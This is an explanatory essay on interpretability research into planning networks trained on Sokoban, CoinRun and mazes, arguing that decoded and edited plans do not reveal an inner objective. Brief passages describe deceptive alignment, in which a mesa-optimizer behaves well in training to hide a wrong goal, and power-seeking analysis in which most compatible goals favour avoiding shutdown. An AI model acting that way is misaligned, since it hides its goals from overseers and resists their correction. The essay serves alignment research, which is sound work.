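# Why finding the plans of trained maze, Sokoban and chess agents does not reveal a known inner objective

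## Learned planners, plans and inner objectives

Some neural networks trained on puzzles and board games plan their moves in advance, although nobody programmed them to. Researchers have looked for these plans inside several of the networks. In the best-studied case, a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they found a plan and changed it, and the network carried out the changed version. An observer can use such a plan to predict what the network is about to do, but can't tell from it what objective the plan serves. People who worry about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals mostly want to know the objective.

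### Policies and planners

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. An agent takes an action, an environment (a game, say) answers with a new observation, and a reward function turns the outcome into a number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as just a function from observations to actions, and when a neural network computes that function it is a policy network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the aim as choosing the policy π that maximises the expected sum of rewards from a starting state s₀:

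V_π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ ]

Here R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The formula requires only that the network's actions score well, whether or not the network plans.

Engineers can program planning into an agent. MuZero, a game-playing system, has a model of its environment, and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search searches possible futures in that model for the action with the best long-run consequences. Anyone with the code can identify the part that plans. A "model-free" agent has no explicit world model to search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built such an agent from standard parts (convolutional layers and LSTMs, a kind of network with memory) and found that it behaved much like a planner. This agent is the usual candidate for a learned planner, a network that forms and uses plans although nobody wrote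 a planning procedure into it. Its behaviour alone couldn't show whether it planned, since a complicated set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give that as their reason for examining the network's internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

Why would training produce a planner that nobody asked for? Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, who supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, offer a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation and each needs its own policy. Training has a budget P of optimization power, measured in bits (roughly, how many times it can halve the set of candidate policies). It spends f(x) of the budget on building a network that can do x bits of optimizing for itself while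 it runs. Training must spread the remainder over all N situations, whereas the network can put its whole x into the one it currently faces. Each situation therefore gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

and as N grows, the x term dominates. With enough different mazes, it pays to learn how to solve mazes instead of memorising routes. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable assumptions, and they expected learned optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The agent that Guez and colleagues had described a few months earlier may already have been an exception.

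### Plans and search

Guez and colleagues said that their agent planned without making precise what that meant. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, working at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tightened the claim by separating plans from search. A plan, in their definition, is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if it meets two conditions:

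- **Prediction.** A simple model m, such as logistic regression, can extract the plan from the network's current internal state with sufficient accuracy. In symbols, aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ), where zₜ is the network's state now, sₖ is a possible later state of the game, and aₖ is the action the network takes there.
- **Causality.** Editing zₜ changes the plan in the way m predicts. If the edit makes m output "left" where it used to output "right", the network goes left.

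A system that searches does more than represent a plan. It generates several candidate plans, which may be partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A driver following someone else's written directions has a plan that causes every turn, but the driver has not searched. Taufeeque and colleagues claimed that their Sokoban network has a causally represented plan and, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense.

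Bush and colleagues define planning differently: an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The disagreement is substantive because an objective would have to be part of the evaluation. A network can satisfy both conditions for a causally represented plan without evaluating anything, and neither condition refers to a goal.

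### Probes and interventions

The simple model m is called a probe. It is usually linear, and researchers train it to predict a given fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 activations for every square, and the probe has 32 weights for each answer. It multiplies the activations by each answer's weights, adds up the products, and outputs the answer with the largest total. With only 160 weights, the probe has little capacity to solve Sokoban by itself. As a check, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board. These did far worse, so most of the information about future pushes had to come from the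 network's own computation.

A good probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers need an intervention, which means editing activations or weights to see whether they cause the behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels in which three boxes stand next to targets and a fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" weights to the activations along the short route and, at the box's starting square, the weights for the direction in which the long route begins. When they made this edit in the last layer, the agent pushed the box along the long route and solved the level in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% when they used vectors from untrained probes. The same edit in the first layer succeeded in 56.2% of attempts.

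A probe can predict an agent's behaviour fairly accurately without being a reliable way to change it. On hard Sokoban levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. But editing the activations with that probe changed the agent's action as intended 7.1% of the time on average. Their box-movement probe scored 86.4, and its edits worked 49.3% of the time.

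### Three objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition doesn't depend on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training procedure is an optimizer, since it searches through network weights for ones that score well. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below").

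There are then three objectives to distinguish. The training objective, also called the base objective, is the reward or loss that training optimises. The inner objective, or mesa-objective, is the criterion that the learned optimizer itself uses to choose between plans. The behavioural objective is whatever best describes what the agent does, regardless of what happens inside it. Formally, it is the reward function that a perfect method of inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, so having one does not show that a system is an optimizer, which it must be to have an inner objective.

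Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how an inner objective can differ from the training objective with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The training objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent with the inner objective of reaching something red would earn the same reward in every training maze as one that aims for doors. The two would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Programmers can look up the training objective because they wrote it, but the inner objective is something that training settled on because it worked. Making the inner objective match the training objective is called the inner alignment problem.

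The mismatch matters because, once training ends, the agent's actions no longer depend on the training objective. In unfamiliar situations, a mesa-optimizer acts on its inner objective, whatever that is. Garriga-Alonso describes the concern in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a short talk on FAR.AI's work: an AI plans towards long-term goals, nobody knows what those goals are, and seizing resources is a useful intermediate step for a great many possible goals. He considers this the most likely source of existential risk without human intervention, though by no means most of the risk overall. Watching behaviour during training offers limited reassurance. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which a capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective behaves well in training because it has modelled what training rewards. An observer who could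 read the inner objective directly could detect the mismatch before the agent met an unfamiliar situation.

### Goal misgeneralization

The first experimental demonstrations of this problem came in 2022. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent got through the levels as capably as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

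This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training. An agent that fails in the ordinary way gets stuck or acts aimlessly. Langosco and colleagues formalize the difference by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, that it is pursuing some reward function or that it is a device following a fixed rule. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent still earns little reward, the goal has misgeneralized. They greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels.

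A follow-up experiment poses a bigger problem for reading a goal from an agent's internals. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest at the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had the same target as the critic, the agent should have stopped there. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far, so the actor and critic had different targets, neither of which was the coin.

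None of this shows an inner objective. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and a network that had learned only a tendency to go right would produce the same result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the term beyond reinforcement learning and adds that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Its definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal. As far as anyone could tell, the behavioural objective changed in CoinRun.

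### Two questions about a network

In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues state the aim of reliably telling whether a neural network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. Research on learned planners has gone much further on whether a network optimizes than on what it optimizes for.

The accompanying paper states without qualification that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) presents its Sokoban network as an example, but leaves open whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. The claim about the network is open to dispute. When FAR.AI announced its earlier work on the network in the post *Pacing Outside the Box*, a commenter asked whether the network used extra thinking time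 to search at all, or only to extract more complicated features from the board, and pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues make internal search a necessary condition for mesa-optimization. Probes, edits and a partial account of the network's wiring provide some evidence on that question, but there is far less evidence about the network's goal. The slides' conclusion lists the plans, a transition model (how each move changes the board) and "sort of a value function", but no goal.

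## Why one plan fits many objectives

Suppose someone builds a perfect plan decoder, a probe that reads off every move a network is about to make, on every level, before the network makes it. The decoder would still not reveal what the network is optimizing for. The argument has four steps:

1. A network that optimizes chooses, on each level, the plan that its inner objective ranks highest.
2. The decoder outputs the chosen plan. It doesn't output the ranking.
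3. If two objectives rank the same plan highest on some level, the decoder's output there is the same whichever objective the network has.
4. If two objectives agree in this way on every training level, decoding plans on those levels can't tell them apart, however many levels the researcher tries.

Editing the plan doesn't identify the objective either. Bush and colleagues edited the plan in the Sokoban network to make the network push a box along the long route, which showed that the plan controls the pushes. But the same edit could work on a network with any objective that normally favours the short route. To tell two such objectives apart, a researcher needs either a level where they favour different plans or access to the part of the network that ranks plans.

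### The objectives that training leaves open

Write B(O, ℓ) for the plans that an objective O ranks highest on a level ℓ, and let R be the training objective. The objectives that plans on the training levels can't separate from R form a set:

M = { O : B(O, ℓ) = B(R, ℓ) for every training level ℓ }

Some members of M are harmless. For example, doubling every reward in R changes no ranking on any level, so it doesn't matter whether a network uses R or 2R. The members that cause problems match R in training but lead to different plans elsewhere, as "reach something red" does once the doors are blue.

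Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define a close relative of M, the training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward. For CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. The set is enormous because training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited. Swapping the rewards of two such states gives another function in the set.

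Krakovna and Kramar use these swaps to predict behaviour. Suppose an agent in a new situation can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on lets it reach n different states that it can keep returning to. For any compatible goal that favours shutting down, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of one of the n states produces another compatible goal, which favours carrying on. If the agent gives distant rewards enough weight, a share n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. To predict behaviour from this share, they assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it at random from the set. The CoinRun result doesn't fit a random pick well. Once the coin has moved, most functions in the set have nothing to do with coins or the ends of levels, yet the agent generally ran to the end. It seems safer to treat M as the objectives that training hasn't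 excluded, without assigning them probabilities. Which of them a network is likely to learn depends on what is easy to learn, and Langosco and colleagues expect proxies that use simpler features than the intended objective or that yield reward more often.

Exact optimality is also too strict a test for a real network. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, apparently to gain time for planning, even though each extra step reduces its reward. Under an exact test, those steps would rule out the training objective itself. Researchers therefore have to tolerate some suboptimal actions, which makes more goals compatible with the network's behavior.

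### A worked example in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on ten-by-ten levels with four boxes and four targets. The reward was −0.1 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. A box that goes on, off and on again earns the same +1 overall as a box that goes on once, so a solution of N steps earns

4 + 10 − 0.1N = 14 − 0.1N

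A solution of 30 steps, the median length in the training set, earns 11.0, and a solution of 34 steps earns 10.6. If rewards simply add up like this, the best plan is always the shortest solution.

Without the step cost, every solution earns 14, so an agent with this rival objective has no preference between 30 steps and 34. Its decoded plans could still always be the shortest ones, because it may break ties that way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is best under the rival, or proxy, goal is also best under the true goal. A level is "possibly" distinguishing if at least one policy that is best under the proxy goal falls short under the true goal by more than a chosen margin. A level with both a 30-step and a 34-step solution is therefore possibly distinguishing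 at any margin below 0.4, although a particular agent may never take the longer route.

Training also discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, which brings the two objectives closer still. Even without a step cost, the finishing bonus is worth about 4.1 at the start of the level if it arrives on step 30 and about 3.7 if it arrives on step 34, so an agent that discounts rewards but has no step cost also hurries. The two objectives can still favor different plans, but only in a rather contrived level. Suppose one plan places its first box on step 17 and finishes on step 30, while another places its first box on step 10 and finishes on step 31, and both place the second and third boxes at the same times. The 31-step plan scores 0.01 higher without the step cost, but the 30-step plan scores 0.03 higher with it.

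Another rival objective keeps the step cost but rewards boxes on tiles of the target's colour. In this version of the game each tile is a single pixel and each type of tile has its own colour, so "target" and "tile of that colour" pick out the same squares on every level. To separate the two, a researcher would have to recolour the targets and use their old colour for ordinary floor. Agents do sometimes follow colour. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

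An objective that rewards boxes for standing against a wall can differ from the training objective even when all the training targets touch walls. If a box starts two pushes from a bare stretch of wall and ten from the nearest target, an agent with this objective pushes it to the bare wall. This objective belongs to M only if the boxes also can't reach any other wall squares, or need more pushes to reach them than to reach the targets. Sokoban levels are enclosed by walls, so an ordinary random level would usually distinguish the two objectives.

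| Rival objective | Levels on which its best plans fit the training objective | Levels that separate it |
|---|---|---|
| No step cost, no discounting | The shortest solution is among its best plans on every level | Any level with a detour, but only if the agent takes it |
| Boxes on tiles of the target's colour | Every level of the standard game | Altered levels, with targets in a new colour and the old colour on bare floor |
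| Boxes against a wall | Levels where the targets are the only wall squares in reach | Levels with bare wall close to the boxes, or with targets away from walls |

### What ordinary levels rule out

Whatever the training levels are, M has more than one member, so plans underdetermine objectives. This is a logical claim, and no experiment bears on it. A separate, empirical claim is that M contains little of interest for agents like the Sokoban network, because random levels with the goal in plain view eliminate most rival objectives and leave hardly any divergence to find. The logical claim would hold even if the empirical one were false.

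The Sokoban results give the empirical claim considerable support. The network trained on 900,000 levels with targets in different places, so it has to locate them in each level. It solved all but seven of 1,000 unseen levels of the same kind (99.3%). An inner objective that regularly sent boxes to the wrong squares would have caused more failures.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy pursuing a proxy goal can pass training if distinguishing levels are rare enough. In their theorem, the return on any level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training may stop up to ε below the best possible average return. If α ≤ ε, some policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level is good enough to pass training. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss can't exceed α.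 The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. But a policy that loses the whole return of 1 on 2% of levels has an average loss of 0.02, so training that gets closer than that to the optimum excludes it. This fits the improvement in CoinRun when the coin was in a random place in 2% of levels.

Random levels don't guarantee that training rules out rival objectives, though. The CoinRun levels were random and varied, with the coin in view, but the coin was always at the end of the level. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward at random within a region around one corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So a trained network can still follow a rival objective that its training levels exclude in principle. Standard Sokoban levels, however many there are, provide no evidence against the rival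 objective based on colour.

To test the empirical claim well, researchers would first list the rival objectives in advance. For each rival, they would measure how often its best plans differ from those of the training objective on training levels, and how much reward an agent would lose by following the rival's plans. Some of the tools for this exist. Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest solutions to their levels, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes each. A version with a different test for success could find a rival's best plans. Researchers would then test the trained network on levels that distinguish the remaining rivals from the training objective. It would be wise to repeat this over several training runs, since different runs might settle on different members of M. High scores on ordinary levels would not be enough, because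 an agent with any objective in M can earn them.

Researchers can also shrink M by choosing the training levels deliberately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training in which a second program, the adversary, picks levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's return and the best return possible. An agent that pursues a proxy goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the adversary supplies more of them. They prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the lowest achievable, the agent is within ε of optimal on any mix of levels. In their grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels led to goal misgeneralization, and existing regret-based methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can build and for which the reward is correct, so it would not cover Sokoban levels with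 a recoloured target if the adversary could only arrange standard ones.

### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function it is maximising. Researchers in that field found that the same behaviour can fit many reward functions long before anyone decoded a plan from the Sokoban network. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the true reward function as fundamentally unidentifiable from behaviour in a single fixed environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that this remains so even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Langosco and colleagues present goal misgeneralization as a similar problem. In CoinRun, the ambiguity was in the training levels, where nothing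 favoured the coin over the end of the level as the goal.

Both papers on inverse reinforcement learning also describe ways to learn more about an agent's reward function. Amin and Singh let the observer change which actions lead to which states and then watch the agent again. If the observer can set these rules freely while the states and actions stay fixed, a small number of experiments recovers the reward function as far as is theoretically possible. Cao and colleagues consider agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random (entropy regularization). How often such an agent picks each action indicates how much better one action is than another, whereas an ordinary optimal agent's choices only show which is best. Watching an entropy-regularized agent pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward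 function up to a constant.

Researchers can apply these remedies to a trained network only by testing it on more and stranger levels, because they can't change the discount factor it was trained with. The theory also assumes that agents behave optimally in each environment. A network may play badly on a strange level, and its plan is then poor evidence about any objective.

The results also complicate the notion of a behavioural objective, because even perfect inverse reinforcement learning recovers a set of objectives from a single environment. An agent therefore has one behavioural objective only relative to a wide enough range of environments.

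### Is an inner objective a fact about a network?

The argument so far assumes that a planning network can have an inner objective distinct from whatever best describes its behaviour. Some critics think this distinction is pointless. They can appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose view *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses. For Dennett, goals are one level of explanation, useful when a system is too complex to explain through its physics or its design. Supposing that a tree seeks sunlight helps us predict its growth, whether or not anything in the tree calculates. Similarly, a good behavioural description might predict what a network will do on new levels as well as its inner objective would. The inner objective might even be a worse guide, because a planner whose internal model of the game breaks down on strange levels won't achieve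 what its objective ranks highest.

A faulty model is a good reason to distinguish how a planner ranks plans from how it predicts their results. A Sokoban planner might rank plans by how many boxes end up on targets but wrongly predict that it can pull boxes as well as push them. It would keep getting boxes stuck in corners, and an observer might conclude that corners are its goal. Someone who had found the ranking and the model separately would know to repair the model. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, and say that this assumption needs further work.

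Another objection is that a network need not represent any reward function. Rewards shaped its weights during training, but the finished network may contain no number that stands for reward. Finding a reward function that fits the network's behaviour doesn't show that the network represents one, because some reward function fits any system, even a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues give the trivial example of a function that awards 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this that the mice don't need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it. The Sokoban network may be a partial example, since it favours short routes even though Taufeeque and colleagues found no step cost in the values it stores along its planned paths.

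This objection is reasonable. If nothing in a network ranks plans, the network has no inner objective, and a detector should report none. But the objection doesn't make plan decoding any more informative, because a decoder gets the same output from a network that produces the right plans by rules of thumb as from one with an objective in M.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a goal can be described at any level of detail, so there is no general way to tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes. In Sokoban, the corresponding pair might be "boxes on targets" and "boxes on targets within 120 steps", the limit that Taufeeque and colleagues set in evaluation. Different systems can also implement the same goal in different ways, so it is hard to decide what a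 probe should look for. And part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard support the point about implementation with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. This is weak evidence about planners, because the small networks sorted data points and had no actions to plan. The classifiers also used only weights, whereas the successful Sokoban probes read activations from a network as it plays. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

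The point about levels of detail is harder to answer because it extends the underdetermination argument beyond the training levels. However many levels a researcher uses to distinguish between possible goals, some finer description of the goal will fit all the results. Some questions about a network's goal still have answers. An experiment can settle whether a network still pushes boxes to the targets after the targets change colour, however we describe its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using goal measures as practical tools in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with several agents.

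If a network contains a step that compares plans, its inner objective is a fact about the network in much the same way that its plan is. A researcher could read the criterion used to compare plans, change it, and check that the network now chooses the plans that score highest on the new criterion, including on levels where the old one would select different plans.

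## Sokoban: plans that can be read and edited

Two groups of researchers have read and edited the plans of Sokoban-playing networks, so Sokoban is a good test of how much finding a plan reveals about an objective. One group also looked for a number showing how highly the network ranked each plan, and didn't find one.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

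Both groups used Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels that Guez and colleagues published. Each level has an eight-by-eight playing area inside its outer walls. The levels are graded unfiltered, medium or hard. For the harder grades, Guez and colleagues kept levels that increasingly well-trained networks had failed to solve.

The network is the DRC, short for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. Each of its layers has a memory shaped like the board. Each update computes a square's new activations from that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, for nine rounds of computation. Every square also receives a summary of the whole board, so information doesn't have to travel one square at a time. The memory carries over from one move to the next. Like the CoinRun agent,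 the network ends in an actor and a critic. It has about 1.29 million weights, and nothing in its design simulates the game or compares candidate moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their copy for 2 billion steps. For comparison, they also trained a ResNet, a standard image-processing network with no memory between moves. It had more than twice as many weights as the DRC but solved 59.4% of medium levels, while the DRC solved 76.6%. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, and it solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Their version of the game gives the network a code for what each square contains instead of a coloured image, and penalises each step by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

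### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues found the first sign of planning in the DRC's behaviour: it solves more levels if it gets time to think before it moves. Researchers provide this time by showing the network the opening position several times and discarding the actions it outputs, so its memory keeps updating while the game stands still. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by a net 4.7 percentage points. The network newly solved 6.87% of the levels and newly failed 2.23%. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the solve rate fell slightly.

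The extra thinking time helps most on levels with long solutions and on levels where a wrong first push makes them unsolvable. In one level, the network without thinking time pushes a box one square to the right, then blocks a third box's path while moving a second box to its target. With thinking time, it moves the second box first and leaves room for the others. On the levels that the network solves only with thinking time, it gets its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it doesn't have that time.

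Bush and colleagues built levels to test whether the thinking time the network needs depends on how far ahead it must look. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With corridors of length 2, the network solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps at length 10 and three at length 14.

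A planner that works backwards from the end of the corridor would behave this way. But so might a network that only passes information about walls and boxes from square to square, since it would also take longer on a longer corridor. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to examine the network's internals.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues probed for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square (Box Push Direction) and the direction from which it will next step onto that square (Agent Approach Direction). Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could fill in the correct answers only after the agent had finished the level.

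The researchers trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe received one layer's activations at a single square, and a baseline probe received only the contents of that square. On most squares the correct answer is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. They therefore scored each of the five answers separately and averaged the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes for box pushes scored 0.87 to 0.93, depending on the layer, and the baseline scored 0.25. For the agent's own movements, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 and the baseline scored 0.23.

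A baseline that reads a single square is easy to beat, so the researchers also gave both kinds of probe the three-by-three patch around the square. On box pushes, the baseline rose to 0.52 and the network's probes to about 0.94. Even with the neighbouring squares included, probes predict future pushes much less accurately from the board than from the network's memory. The small gain for the network's probes also suggests that the network stores each square's part of the plan mainly at that square.

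Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, with one entry for each of the next ten actions. Even probes given a layer's activations for the entire board did only a little better than probes given the raw board, which counts against this hypothesis. The plan instead seems to be a map of arrows showing where each box will go, with no explicit order of moves, such as which box goes first.

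Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar map in their own network, using hard levels that a player can't solve by going for the nearest target. Their box-direction probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Fifty steps is longer than the median training solution, so the map often covers all the pushes left in a level. A comparable probe scored 84.5 on the ResNet, close to the 86.4 for the DRC, so a network can represent a plan even without memory to improve it between moves.

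### How the plan forms

Because the DRC updates its memory three times per move, Bush and colleagues could decode the map after each update and watch it develop. Chains of arrows grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, and several chains can grow during the same update. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, a standard technique that works from both ends of a problem at once. Across 1,000 episodes with five thinking steps each, the map predicted the agent's later moves more accurately as the updates went on.

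The map also changes when part of it can't work. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a short corridor to a target. Pushing the box into the corridor would stop the agent from reaching the side it must push from next, and would also cut it off from another box. Over the following updates, the arrows switch to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, the only one the first box can reach. The arrows for the second box then switch to a different target. Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. They selected these examples from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that revisions happen, but not how often.

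The researchers also tried boards unlike any in training. When they removed the player, arrows still connected boxes to targets. In some of these levels the completed plan later vanished, and they can't explain why. The network also handled boards with five or six boxes and as many targets. When a new wall blocked a planned route partway through a level, the arrows went around it. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the arrows only sometimes switched to it.

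From these cases, Bush and colleagues infer that the network searches for plans that achieve the goal of connecting boxes to targets. This is the closest either group comes to naming an inner objective. The unusual boards rule out some narrow alternatives, such as a routine that works only with exactly four boxes. But Bush and colleagues infer the criterion from the shape of the plans, and many criteria would produce plans of that shape. There may also be no criterion, since a mechanism that extends lines from boxes and targets until they touch would produce the same arrows without ranking anything.

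### Editing the plan

Both groups also edited the map. In addition to the levels with a long and a short route for a box, Bush and colleagues made levels in which the agent itself can walk to the boxes by a long or a short path. They used the same kind of edit to steer it onto the long path. They made 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way.

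| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probes | Agent's path: untrained probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied widely across sets of random weights, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain in most rows. The trained probes still did better in every layer.

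Edits can also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made another 200 corridor levels, called Cutoff levels, in which the agent starts one square further from the box at the entrance. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of them. When the researchers added an arrow that directed either the agent into the corridor or the box out of the way, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. The added arrow partly substituted for the extra thinking time that normally helps the agent.

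Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, editing plans at arbitrary moments in hard levels, where adding a probe's weights to the activations wasn't enough. Instead, they calculated the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level, and they set the scores for the other directions to zero. This method produced their average success rate of 49.3% for box directions.

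Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box against a wall that it later had to come away from, and the network tended not to follow such edits. So the researchers also calculated a best-case success rate. They tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck in an obvious way. This rate was 82.5%. When the researchers stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

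Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a simple reason why the network can look as if it has a goal and resists edits that conflict with it. Their edit changes the activations at one square, while those at all the other squares still describe the old plan. The network may be acting on the larger share of its information, whether or not it has any preference about the outcome.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode the plan and how many extra medium levels the network solved when given five thinking steps. The two rose together, as one would expect if the network uses thinking time to improve the plan. But many things improve early in training, so this is weaker evidence than the edits that the plan matters.

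### The missing value of a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained some probes to predict what the network would do next, and these did much worse than the probe for box directions. The next-target probe, which predicts which target will receive the next box, scored 54.3, and edits with it had the intended effect only 4.6% of the time. A probe for which box the agent would move next scored 74.2, and edits with it worked 5.5% of the time.

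Of all these probes, the next-target probe sounds the most like a probe for a goal. It is weak, so the researchers found no good way to read the order in which the network fills the targets. The network doesn't ignore the targets, though, since one set of activations in the third layer marks their squares almost perfectly (97.8). Even a perfect next-target probe would show only where the next box is going, not why the network sends it there.

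Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for values inside the network, which bears more directly on objectives. Their definition of search requires a network to score competing plans in some way. They trained probes to predict the critic's estimate of future reward. Probes given a layer's activations for the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that estimate, while probes given a single square explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network scored several routes, the single-square probes might show one value along one route and a different value along another. The researchers looked for this pattern and didn't find it.

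They suspect that the whole-board probes succeed by counting the squares the agent has yet to walk on. Every solved level gives the same reward for its boxes, so the number of steps remaining almost completely determines the reward still to come. A probe can therefore predict reward very accurately from the plan's length, even if the network never uses reward to choose the plan.

The researchers also checked whether the levels that need more thinking steps are those on which the search algorithm A* has to examine more positions, and found at best a weak relationship. From this result and the missing values, they concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search, though they allow that it might search with a different heuristic.

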